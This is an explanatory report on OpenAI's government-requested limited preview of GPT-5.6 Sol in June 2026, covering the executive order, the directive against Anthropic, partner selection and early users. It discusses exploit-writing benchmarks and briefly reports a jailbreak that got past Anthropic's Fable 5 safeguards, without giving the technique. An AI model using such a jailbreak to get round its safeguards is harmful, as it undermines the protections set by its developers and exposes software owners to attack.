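# The roughly 20 trusted partners given early access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026

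## Why GPT-5.6 Sol was first released to a small group

GPT-5.6 Sol is an AI model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced on 26 June 2026. For the first 13 days, only selected organizations, which OpenAI called "trusted partners", could use it. There were about 20 at the start. OpenAI did not name them, and neither the company nor the US government published the criteria for choosing them. OpenAI began releasing the model to ordinary users and developers on 9 July.

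OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it was starting with a limited preview because the government had asked for one. The company did not say which officials had asked or what worried them. What is publicly known about both points comes mostly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The GPT-5.6 models and their cyber capability

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes. Sol is the most capable, Terra is a mid-priced model that OpenAI rated about level with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at half the cost, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $30 per million output tokens for Sol, compared with $1 and $6 for Luna. The limited preview covered all three models. Partners used them through OpenAI's API, which lets developers build the models into their own software, and through Codex, OpenAI's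 coding agent.

OpenAI announced gains in coding, biology and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity gains are the most relevant to the restricted release. A model that can find flaws in software can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Attackers have the harder job because, after finding a flaw, they also need an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of someone else's machine.

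*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far AI models could get with that job. The study gave each model 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, along with their official fixes. It tested for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, through reading and writing memory that should be out of reach, to running code of the attacker's choosing. Eight publicly available models routinely got as far as a crash. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, ever ran code of the attacker's choosing, on a single bug and with the help of OpenAI's own command-line tool. Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, did so on 18 of the 41. Anthropic had not put that model on general sale. It had shared it with selected partners in April, as the technology news site The Information noted when it compared the two companies' releases.

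When OpenAI launched Sol, it said the model was "competitive with" Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and used about a third as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol under government access* described the two models as level on OpenAI's chart, with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 still ahead. OpenAI published the exact scores on 9 July in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced general availability.

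| Model | Developer | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 78% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 33.2% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests and safeguards, explains how these percentages were calculated. For each of 41 bugs, OpenAI counted how many of 16 capabilities the model showed in at least one of five attempts, divided by 16, and then averaged the results. Sol's score of 73.5% therefore means that it showed just under 12 capabilities on an average bug, compared with between seven and eight for GPT-5.5. Because the score is an average, it does not mean that Sol succeeded on three quarters of the bugs, and it does not show how often Sol reached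 the last step. OpenAI also ran its cyber tests with reduced safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have met refusals that did not occur in the tests.

OpenAI rates how dangerous a model is under its internal Preparedness Framework. A model rates "High" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It rates "Critical", the top rating, if it can, without human help, write working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

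OpenAI tested whether Sol had reached Critical by having it search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including the browsers Chromium and Firefox, sometimes for days at a time. Sol found bugs and built some of the components of an exploit. In one case, it gained some control through a memory flaw that GPT-5.5 had only managed to use to crash the program. But Sol did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgment about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could use.

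OpenAI therefore rated Sol as High, below Critical. It had rated GPT-5.5 and two earlier models the same way, so Sol had the same rating as a model the public could already use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026, updated 9 July) includes results from outside testers, who disagreed somewhat about how much Sol improved on GPT-5.5. Irregular, a security lab, found Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a larger improvement. In its simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, Sol finished 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 2. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and it already had access. It added that its simulated networks were smaller and simpler than real ones.

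### The June 2 executive order

When OpenAI was ready to launch, the US government had announced a procedure for models of this kind but had not finished building it. President Trump had signed the relevant order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), he had called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and later signed a narrower version.

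Section 3 of the order, on the release of new models, requires federal agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must also work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model qualifies, give the government early access to it, and work with the government to select "trusted partners" who would also get early access. The stated purpose of that early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

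The order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". News reports often described this access as coming before the model's public release instead. Selected partners then have the model too, for a second period that has no minimum or maximum length in the order. The order also sets no number of partners.

Under subsection 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. On paper, then, a developer could decline to take part without breaking any rule in the order.

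The agencies had 60 days for the test and the framework. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass et al., 2026) gives the deadline as 1 August. Several other tasks were due within 30 days, by 2 July. One was to help state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the 24th day, before any of the deadlines and before there was a finished framework for the company to join.

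### The directive to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration took much blunter action against Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model that it had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) dates the launch to three days before the government stepped in.

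Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

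Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had watched a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that it said other public models could also find. Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

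The government relaxed the restrictions in stages. It first allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies on 26 June, the day of OpenAI's launch, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5 came back days later. Anthropic had by then added further cybersecurity safeguards, according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026).

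### The request to OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that OpenAI had been previewing the model to government officials for about a month before the launch, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. OpenAI confirmed publicly that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, but it gave no dates.

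An anonymous source told Axios that this work had started before Anthropic withdrew its models. If so, the Anthropic directive did not prompt the talks, though it may well have changed their tone. Axios wrote that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but was not prepared for such severe limits, which included government approval of each customer.

Part of the difficulty was that nobody had settled how companies should brief the government on new models. One person told Bloomberg that AI companies did not know whom to brief, how far ahead of a launch, or in how much detail (*Trump Tightens Grip On AI, Asks OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Release*, carried by NDTV).

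The request became public on 25 June, when The Information reported it. Later that day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cited a single anonymous source in naming the two White House offices behind it: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

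The June 2 executive order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of designing the framework, and requires them to consult the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, among others. If the Axios source was right, the request came from the offices of those two officials, not from the agencies in charge.

Altman had told his employees the day before, Wednesday 24 June. Two people familiar with the meeting told The Information that he announced a limited preview for a small group of partners and said the government had asked for it. One of them said he called it the best way to get to a wide release quickly. Bloomberg's single anonymous source said Altman described officials as increasingly anxious about the most advanced models and told employees to work with the administration on its safety concerns even where the company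 disagreed. In a memo the next day, he wrote that he hoped for a more general release a "couple of weeks later".

Altman also spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Wednesday, the Associated Press reported in a story The Journal published as *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Altman later told CNBC that he had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the weeks before the general release.

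The content of the call on 24 June is less certain. An anonymous source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. His department, which had issued the directive to Anthropic, also includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. CAISI later tested GPT-5.6 before its general release, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

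### The reason for the request

The fullest explanation of the government's motive also comes from an anonymous source, whose employer Axios did not identify. The source said that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that the government wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models that strong. The source denied that the administration was taking a heavier hand in general. The White House told reporters that week only that it was collaborating with AI companies on the challenges of scaling the technology.

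The explanation is plausible for Sol, whose ExploitBench score was within a point of Mythos Preview's and far above that of any model the public could use. It is weaker for Terra and Luna, which OpenAI also held back, because Terra scored only five points above GPT-5.5 and Luna scored well below it. The government and OpenAI may have found it simpler to treat the three models as one release, but neither has explained the decision.

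OpenAI's release of an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, on 22 June, two days before Altman spoke to his staff, makes the matter more puzzling. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, another test of hacking ability, where Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. Axios found that the release drew little of the political pushback that Anthropic had met. Neither the White House nor OpenAI answered its questions about this.

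The two benchmarks measure different things, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Lee and Brumley point out that a model succeeds on CyberGym mainly by making a program crash on a known bug. Public models could already do that on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview stood out by also writing working exploits. An official concerned about working exploits could reasonably have worried more about Sol than about GPT-5.5-Cyber. This explanation is inferred from the test results, and no official gave it to Axios as the reason.

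A second reason, compatible with the first, is that the framework was unfinished. According to the Axios source, the two White House offices wanted the limits while the administration worked out how to test new models. OpenAI publicly gave much the same account, saying it was accepting a short-term step while it helped develop the framework and a "repeatable process for future model releases". The company also gave a safety reason in its launch announcement. It said benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and cited that uncertainty as one reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. But it objected to the government's part in the process, which it did not want to become "the long-term default".

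How free OpenAI was to refuse is disputed. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company regarded its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. There is no public sign of a legal order to OpenAI. In July a White House official went further, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the company alone decides the timing and scope of a release.

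Critics saw a de facto licensing system. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had already accused the government of turning existing legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had had an informal licensing system with no consistent rules since Mythos.

The official's description fits the text of the order, and the critics' description fits OpenAI's situation. Less than two weeks before Altman spoke to his staff, a single letter from the Commerce Department had led a competitor to take its best models off the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI employees worried about what this meant for their own releases. Altman reportedly told staff to work with officials despite disagreements, which suggests he did not think OpenAI could realistically refuse.

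## How the partners were chosen

OpenAI executives said at a press briefing on 26 June that the company proposed the customers and the government responded. Neither side has published the exchange, so any account of the selection relies on that briefing, OpenAI's help page for the preview, reported lines from a staff memo, and remarks by unnamed White House officials.

### From a list of names to working access

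OpenAI first drew up a list of customers, sent it to the government and got feedback, according to executives quoted in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan reported the same account from the company. The executives did not explain in either report how OpenAI had compiled the list or whether officials could add names.

The administration approved the companies OpenAI put forward, except for "a handful of entities" located outside the United States, according to a single anonymous White House official quoted in The Washington Post's *OpenAI says the U.S. government will vet users*.

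If that is right, OpenAI proposed more partners than it launched with. It may have proposed about 25, if the roughly 20 partners were those left after the exclusions. That figure is an inference, because the official gave no totals and may have been counting organizations that OpenAI meant to add later.

It is also unclear who decided on 20. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI told employees it would give 20 partners access, and that one way to get it would be through Amazon's Bedrock, a platform for running AI models. Officials may have set a limit, OpenAI may have chosen a number it could manage, or 20 may be how many partners passed the review.

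OpenAI's help page, *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, describes the later steps. OpenAI contacted the selected organizations directly. Invited organizations followed the instructions to enroll, but enrolling did not by itself give them access to the model. OpenAI warned that "additional review may be required" and that it might enable access on a rolling basis.

OpenAI did not say who carried out this additional review. It could have been the government, OpenAI's own staff, or both, so the order of the steps is partly a guess. Roytburg and Nolan reported that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model, so the first group must have been cleared before activation. Clearance probably came before the invitation too, but OpenAI could have invited some organizations while it waited for the government's reply.

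OpenAI activated access for specific API organizations (the accounts through which developers use its models) or specific Codex workspaces. Approval for one did not include the other. A large company could therefore count as one trusted partner even if only some of its teams could use GPT-5.6.

Two days before the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned OpenAI against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies. The call may have complicated the review. OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials, according to The Information's reporting as summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. No report establishes whether the additional agencies looked at the customer list or only at the model.

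### OpenAI's conditions

According to OpenAI's help page, participation was limited to organizations with an OpenAI account representative, the person who handles the company's dealings with a business customer. Individuals were not eligible, and a paid ChatGPT plan did not make anyone eligible. There was no public application or waitlist, and OpenAI's support staff could not add anyone.

Members of Trusted Access for Cyber and alpha testers of GPT-5.6 had no automatic right to join the limited preview. Trusted Access for Cyber is a separate OpenAI program that gives verified security workers more of its models' cyber capabilities. Members who had completed its identity checks could still use only the models available through that program. OpenAI told the alpha testers, who had access to GPT-5.6 before the preview began, to ask their account representatives about their status.

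These rules determined which customers were eligible. Having an account representative was apparently not enough, because OpenAI told organizations that already had one to ask that person about eligibility. OpenAI did not say how it chose among eligible customers, or whether it considered their security practices, technical skill, contract size or something else.

The conditions show that partners needed an existing business relationship with OpenAI. That fits awkwardly with the June 2 executive order, which lists stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure as one purpose of early access. Under OpenAI's rules, a power company or hospital group without an account representative could not get access, however important its systems were. Security workers did not qualify just because OpenAI had already verified them.

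OpenAI may still have favored infrastructure operators among its existing customers. Its published conditions neither show this nor rule it out.

A more practical explanation for the account representative rule is that existing business customers suited the way OpenAI collected feedback. OpenAI was using the preview to find out whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work, and wrote at launch that it wanted feedback so it could reduce unnecessary refusals and delays. It asked partners to send product feedback to their account representatives, who also answered questions about access and permitted uses. Existing customers were also easy to identify by name to the government, which would have been much harder with an open sign-up. OpenAI has not given either of these as its reason.

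### The government's criteria

OpenAI's executives said they could not share details of how the White House was approving customers. It is unclear from WIRED's paraphrase whether they did not know the details or were not free to share them. The executives added that the company just sent a list and got feedback, which suggests that OpenAI may have seen the government's answers without learning much about the reasons for them.

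Location is the only criterion that has come to light, and the evidence for it comes from the official who spoke to The Washington Post. The official did not say that the administration excluded organizations because they were abroad, and this may only have been something they had in common. The official also did not say whether the administration had removed every foreign organization on the list. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* later described the approved partners as U.S. companies and organizations, which suggests that it had.

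A rule about location would also differ from the directive the government had just applied to Anthropic, which was based on individuals' nationality. The official's remark about GPT-5.6 concerned where an organization was located. Under a location rule, a foreign company's American subsidiary might qualify even if its parent did not. No report describes a rule on foreign owners, or on foreign employees of an American partner.

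The exclusions may have been temporary. At the same briefing, OpenAI's executives said they planned to add more customers the following week, including some international partners. Officials may have wanted the first group to be American without having any objection to the foreign organizations themselves.

Later reporting on the government's plans does not explain how the June partners were chosen. In July, CNBC reported that a new government program called Gold Eagle would create a central body to decide which partners got access to future AI models. Quartz (2026) attributed this to a single person familiar with the matter. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasted the plan with existing programs whose partners the companies chose themselves, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The outlet wrote that AI labs had made these decisions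 themselves "until now", but the GPT-5.6 preview had already departed from that practice.

The administration finished the framework required by the executive order by early August but decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the list of trusted partners was still unknown to the public and much of the industry. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish which partners would qualify or whether foreign governments could be among them. Even a published framework might not have explained the June decisions, because officials made them before it existed.

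It is not known which office gave OpenAI its feedback. The executives spoke of the White House, and The Washington Post's source worked there. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy are the obvious candidates because they reportedly asked for the limited release, but no report links either one to the partner list. Lutnick's call suggests that the Commerce Department also wanted a say. Axios reported that under the August framework, various administration officials would review new models, with no single office in charge. The June review may have worked similarly, without one office making the decision.

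### Whether the government approved the partners

OpenAI and the White House described the government's role in ways that are hard to fit together.

| Date (2026) | Who described it | Description | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Altman, in a memo to staff | The government is "approving access customer by customer" | The Information |
| 26 June | OpenAI, in its launch announcement | The partners' participation "has been shared with the government" | OpenAI |
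| 26 June | OpenAI executives, at a briefing | OpenAI sends a list and gets feedback | WIRED |
| Late June | An anonymous White House official | The administration signed off on the list, except for some foreign entities | The Washington Post |
| July | An unnamed White House official | "No such permission is required or granted" | Axios |

OpenAI's public account was more cautious than what Altman told his staff, since a company can share a list of names purely for information. OpenAI softened the account further on its help page, where it said it was working "in coordination with the government". The launch announcement had said that the preview was at the government's request.

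Reporters nevertheless treated the arrangement as government approval. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had announced in its blog post that the government would approve users, although the post contains only the weaker wording. The Associated Press also reported that the Trump administration had approved the partners. These reports may reflect what executives said at the briefing. Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI itself said customers needed government clearance.

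The Washington Post's source is the best evidence that officials influenced the selection, since they changed who got the model if they excluded some of OpenAI's choices. The account also supports Altman's memo from the government's side of the negotiations. A White House official had less reason to emphasize the government's part in the delay than Altman, who was explaining unwelcome news to his employees and had some reason to do so.

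The July statement is harder to reconcile with the rest. The official was responding to an Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the general release, so the denial was about permission to launch GPT-5.6 publicly, not about the June customer list. But the official also left the scope of releases to the companies, and scope would normally include who gets the model.

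All five descriptions can be true if officials accepted or rejected the names and OpenAI followed their decisions because it had agreed to, not because the law required it. The July official made a similar legal argument, citing the executive order's bar on mandatory licensing and describing tests and meetings with government experts as voluntary.

This reading works only if "permission" is defined narrowly. An administration that signs off on a list has granted permission in the ordinary sense, even if nobody needed a license. Smillie reported that OpenAI used similar language about the general release, saying it had received a green light from US government leadership.

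There is no report that OpenAI ignored the government's feedback and gave the model to an organization the government had excluded. Nobody knows how officials would have reacted, so it is unclear whether the feedback was only advice or whether OpenAI needed their approval.

Anthropic's experience gave OpenAI a reason to want an explicit answer from the government on each customer. Anthropic had worked with the government on security flaws in Fable before releasing it, and officials raised no objection when the company announced its plans, according to The Information's account in The Decoder. The government forced the model offline anyway. After that, OpenAI could not safely treat silence from officials as consent, though it has not said that this was why it accepted the arrangement.

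The government had influenced a release without a legal order before. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described an earlier White House intervention over Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but the government could threaten to make an already poor relationship worse. The same kind of pressure would explain how OpenAI could regard its participation as voluntary while Altman told his staff that the government was approving customers.

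The government probably did approve the first group in practice, though it had no evident legal power to require OpenAI to seek approval. This conclusion depends heavily on Altman's memo and the account of one anonymous official, but the executives' description of the procedure is consistent with both.

### OpenAI's objections

Altman objected to the arrangement from the start. He told employees in the memo that OpenAI had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model", Axios reported, citing The Information. On launch day, he wrote on X: "I just dont like the idea of the government picking the customers."

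"Picking" probably overstates the government's role. By the executives' account, OpenAI chose the names it put forward, and the only reported government intervention was to remove some of them. OpenAI therefore shares responsibility for the makeup of the first group. Certain foreign organizations may have been missing because of officials, but OpenAI decided which American customers to propose.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI argued that government control of access kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The point about defenders is the most serious, because helping them was part of the government's case for early access. If Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, as OpenAI maintained, each week of restricted access also delayed repairs. The argument is weaker if attackers would have gained as much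 from an immediate public release, and OpenAI's tests could not show whether they would have.

OpenAI accepted limits on access in principle. It already ran Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, and it gave its own safety reasons for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. Altman told CNBC on 9 July that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next release to go much more smoothly.

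By Altman's standard, the June process was reasonably fast, since the preview lasted 13 days. It is hard to call it understandable when OpenAI's executives could not tell reporters how the government made its decisions. It is impossible to judge whether the process was fair without knowing who was on the list and why officials removed some names.

### The criticism of informal licensing

Critics outside the company were mainly concerned that the government was exercising power without clear rules. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, wrote on the day of the launch that federal AI policy had become "increasingly draconian and opaque". Ball had an interest in the matter, having announced the week before that he would join OpenAI in July to work on policy. But he had made much the same criticism of the White House's earlier intervention over Mythos, which he called "an informal, highly improvised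 licensing regime".

Jonathan Iwry's charge that the government was using existing legal powers for a new purpose fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, because the government is not known to have used any legal power against OpenAI. Ball's word "informal" better describes the GPT-5.6 preview.

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond called the arrangement "CFIUS-but-for-API-access", after the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. The comparison fits the only reported criterion, since the excluded organizations were abroad. But CFIUS works under a statute, while the officials who reviewed OpenAI's customers had no published rules.

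Roytburg and Nolan reported that critics warned that, without published criteria or a way to appeal, the government could discriminate between companies, and those it treated badly would have no legal recourse. The critics were thinking mostly of AI developers trying to reach the market, but their point applies at least as strongly to customers. Because there was no public application, an organization that officials removed from the list might never have learned that OpenAI had proposed it. Outsiders would be unable to tell it from an organization that OpenAI had not considered.

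There is no evidence that officials used the GPT-5.6 list to reward friends or punish opponents. The secrecy is a weakness of the process because it would make such favoritism hard to detect.

In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, strongly criticized the policy of having officials decide secretly, case by case, who could use the most advanced models. He also expected them to restrict early access almost entirely to Americans, which he thought would be a big problem.

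Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the first few weeks of a delay did little harm, because other preparations for a release take time anyway. He also took the request to OpenAI as a sign that the administration was not simply trying to damage Anthropic. That eases the worry about discrimination between developers, but not the worry about customers. He did not blame the executive order, which he had cautiously supported as better than no formal process. He thought the White House would have intervened without it.

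The main replies to the critics are that the arrangement was voluntary and temporary. It was legally voluntary, but that doesn't show how much pressure OpenAI was under. It did prove temporary for GPT-5.6 itself, since OpenAI met Altman's timetable for the general release.

The government's involvement in choosing partners may not have been temporary. The executive order provides for joint selection in future releases, and the Gold Eagle report suggested a larger government role. The White House disputed that report too. An official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

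The August framework gave participating companies more formal arrangements to follow, but it did not resolve the complaint about secrecy. In Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The administration may have had security reasons for keeping it private. Companies in the process can learn what the government expects, but an organization that hopes to become a trusted partner still has no published standard to meet.

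## Who the partners were

When the preview began on 26 June, OpenAI had not named any of the roughly 20 customers with access to GPT-5.6, according to the Associated Press story in The Journal. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed what kinds of organizations the customers were either. When OpenAI announced the general release on 9 July, it credited "trusted partners" with helping to test its safeguards but again did not name them.

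As of early December 2026, it appears that no official or leaked list has surfaced and no organization has announced that it belonged to the first group. A company could have mentioned its membership without reporters noticing.

Customer testimonials, reviews and safety tests suggest that more than 30 people and organizations used GPT-5.6 early, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. None of it shows that any of them was in the first group of roughly 20 partners.

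### The count of 20

The figure of 20 comes from reporters. OpenAI gave no number in its launch announcement, which refers to "a small group of trusted partners" and "a select group of trusted partners and organizations".

Before the launch, Bloomberg reported that the model would go to 20 partners at first. The version of the story that NDTV carried attributed this to a single anonymous source. On launch day, Axios used both "around 20 companies" and "around 20 partners" in the same article. The AP reported "roughly 20 customers". The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) gave an exact figure in its headline but roughly 20 in its text.

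These reports may not be independent. Bloomberg's source described a plan that Altman had discussed with his staff. Axios and the AP did not say where they got their figures, which may have come from OpenAI, whose executives briefed the press that day. Still, the reports agree closely, and there is no sign that OpenAI disputed the number.

The outlets also used different terms for the group, including "customers", "partners" and "companies". Customers or partners could include universities, nonprofits or government agencies. Axios used "companies" and "partners" interchangeably, so its use of "companies" is weak evidence that all of them were businesses. OpenAI's phrase "trusted partners and organizations" could also cover members that weren't businesses.

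The AP's figure covered customers approved "so far". OpenAI may have activated approved accounts at different times, so fewer than 20 organizations may have been using the model on the first day.

The number is also less reliable for later dates. On 8 July, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) still described a preview limited to about 20 vetted partners, although OpenAI had planned to add more companies by then. Either few companies joined, or the article repeated the launch figure.

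### Early use and membership

The evidence for each name falls into one of three grades:

- **Confirmed:** a statement or document shows that the organization belonged to the first group.
- **Early user:** the person or organization used GPT-5.6 before 9 July, but the evidence does not establish at what stage or under which arrangement.
- **Assumed:** someone has stated or implied that the person or organization had early access, without showing it.

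Early use does not prove that an organization was in the first group, because there were several other ways to get the model before 9 July. Alpha testers had it before the preview began, and any organizations that OpenAI added after 26 June would also have used it before its general release.

Outside safety testers also had access. They included METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute also tested Sol. Unlike ordinary customers, METR could read the model's raw reasoning and use a version without the usual safeguards, according to YouTube Summaries' *GPT-5.6 launches government-gated, and we can't use it* (2026), a third-party summary of a video by the developer Theo Browne.

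These testers are among the best-documented early users of GPT-5.6, but they were probably not trusted partners. OpenAI said at the launch that outside experts would keep testing the safeguards during the preview, and it described that work separately from the partners' access. In July it credited "expert organizations" and "trusted partners" as two groups. The UK institute would also have been an odd choice of partner, since it belongs to a foreign government and US officials had reportedly removed some foreign organizations from OpenAI's list.

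Amazon and the chip company Cerebras may also have handled the model as suppliers. The Next Web reported on launch day that Sol was available on Amazon's Bedrock platform. OpenAI did not mention Bedrock in its announcement, but it did say that Sol would launch on Cerebras hardware in July. Either supplier could have needed early access for technical reasons. That would not make it one of the roughly 20 customers, and neither OpenAI nor the reports describe it as one.

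### The companies quoted in OpenAI's July announcement

The largest set of names comes from OpenAI's announcement of the general release, which included 11 customer testimonials in one group and nine in another. The first group opens with Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and the second with Lovable, whose product builds apps from written instructions.

Cursor had tested GPT-5.6 but apparently not yet offered it to customers. Its president, Oskar Schulz, referred to the company's "early evals" of the model and looked forward to bringing it to users. Lovable seems to have gone further, since its co-founder Fabian Hedin called GPT-5.6 one of the models "now used by Lovable" and gave figures for its performance in the company's product.

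The browser company Tabbit keeps a machine-translated copy of OpenAI's post that lists the companies in both sets. A translated copy is a weaker source than the original, but its totals of 11 and nine match. The names are:

- **First set:** Cursor, Qodo, Notion, Cognition, Rogo, Ramp, Shopify, Cisco, Clio, Balyasny Asset Management and Basis.
- **Second set:** Lovable, ModelML, Triple Whale, PlayCo, Canva, Microsoft, Base44, Legora and Figma.

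All 20 companies count as early users. OpenAI introduced the second set as the experience of "early customers testing GPT‑5.6". It did not introduce the first set that way, but those companies were quoted about the model on release day, so they had presumably tried it beforehand.

The total of 20 probably matches the size of the first group by coincidence. OpenAI did not present these companies as its trusted partners, and the total combines two sets from different parts of the announcement, one on efficiency and coding and the other on office work. By July, OpenAI could also choose quotes from a wider pool that included former alpha testers and any later additions to the preview. If the two lists were the same, every partner would have had to agree to endorse the model publicly less than two weeks after OpenAI had declined to name any of them.

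The companies' locations are a stronger reason for doubt. At least four of the 20 are headquartered outside the United States: Lovable in Sweden, Canva in Australia, and Shopify and Clio in Canada. If officials removed every foreign organization from OpenAI's list, these four were not in the first group, unless any qualified through an American subsidiary. They could have used GPT-5.6 as alpha testers or joined the preview later.

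Some of the companies quoted in OpenAI's announcement were probably in the first group. Partners needed an OpenAI account representative, and the quoted companies are likely to have one. An American company such as Cisco or Microsoft also fits the reported conditions better than Canva does. But many other OpenAI customers would fit them equally well, so this does not identify any particular partner.

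The testimonials also don't reliably show what kinds of organizations were in the first group. They come mostly from makers of business software, including coding, legal, financial and design tools. None of the 20 operates the kind of critical infrastructure that the June 2 executive order was meant to protect. The first group may have had a similar makeup, or OpenAI may have chosen to feature these companies because customers would recognize them. An infrastructure operator or security firm might also have preferred not to publicize its access.

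### Alpha testers who lost access

The fullest account of the alpha test comes from Every, a media and software company. In *Vibe Check*, Parrott (2026) described how she and her colleagues used Sol in their daily work for about a month. They lost access at the end of June, while the model "went through government review".

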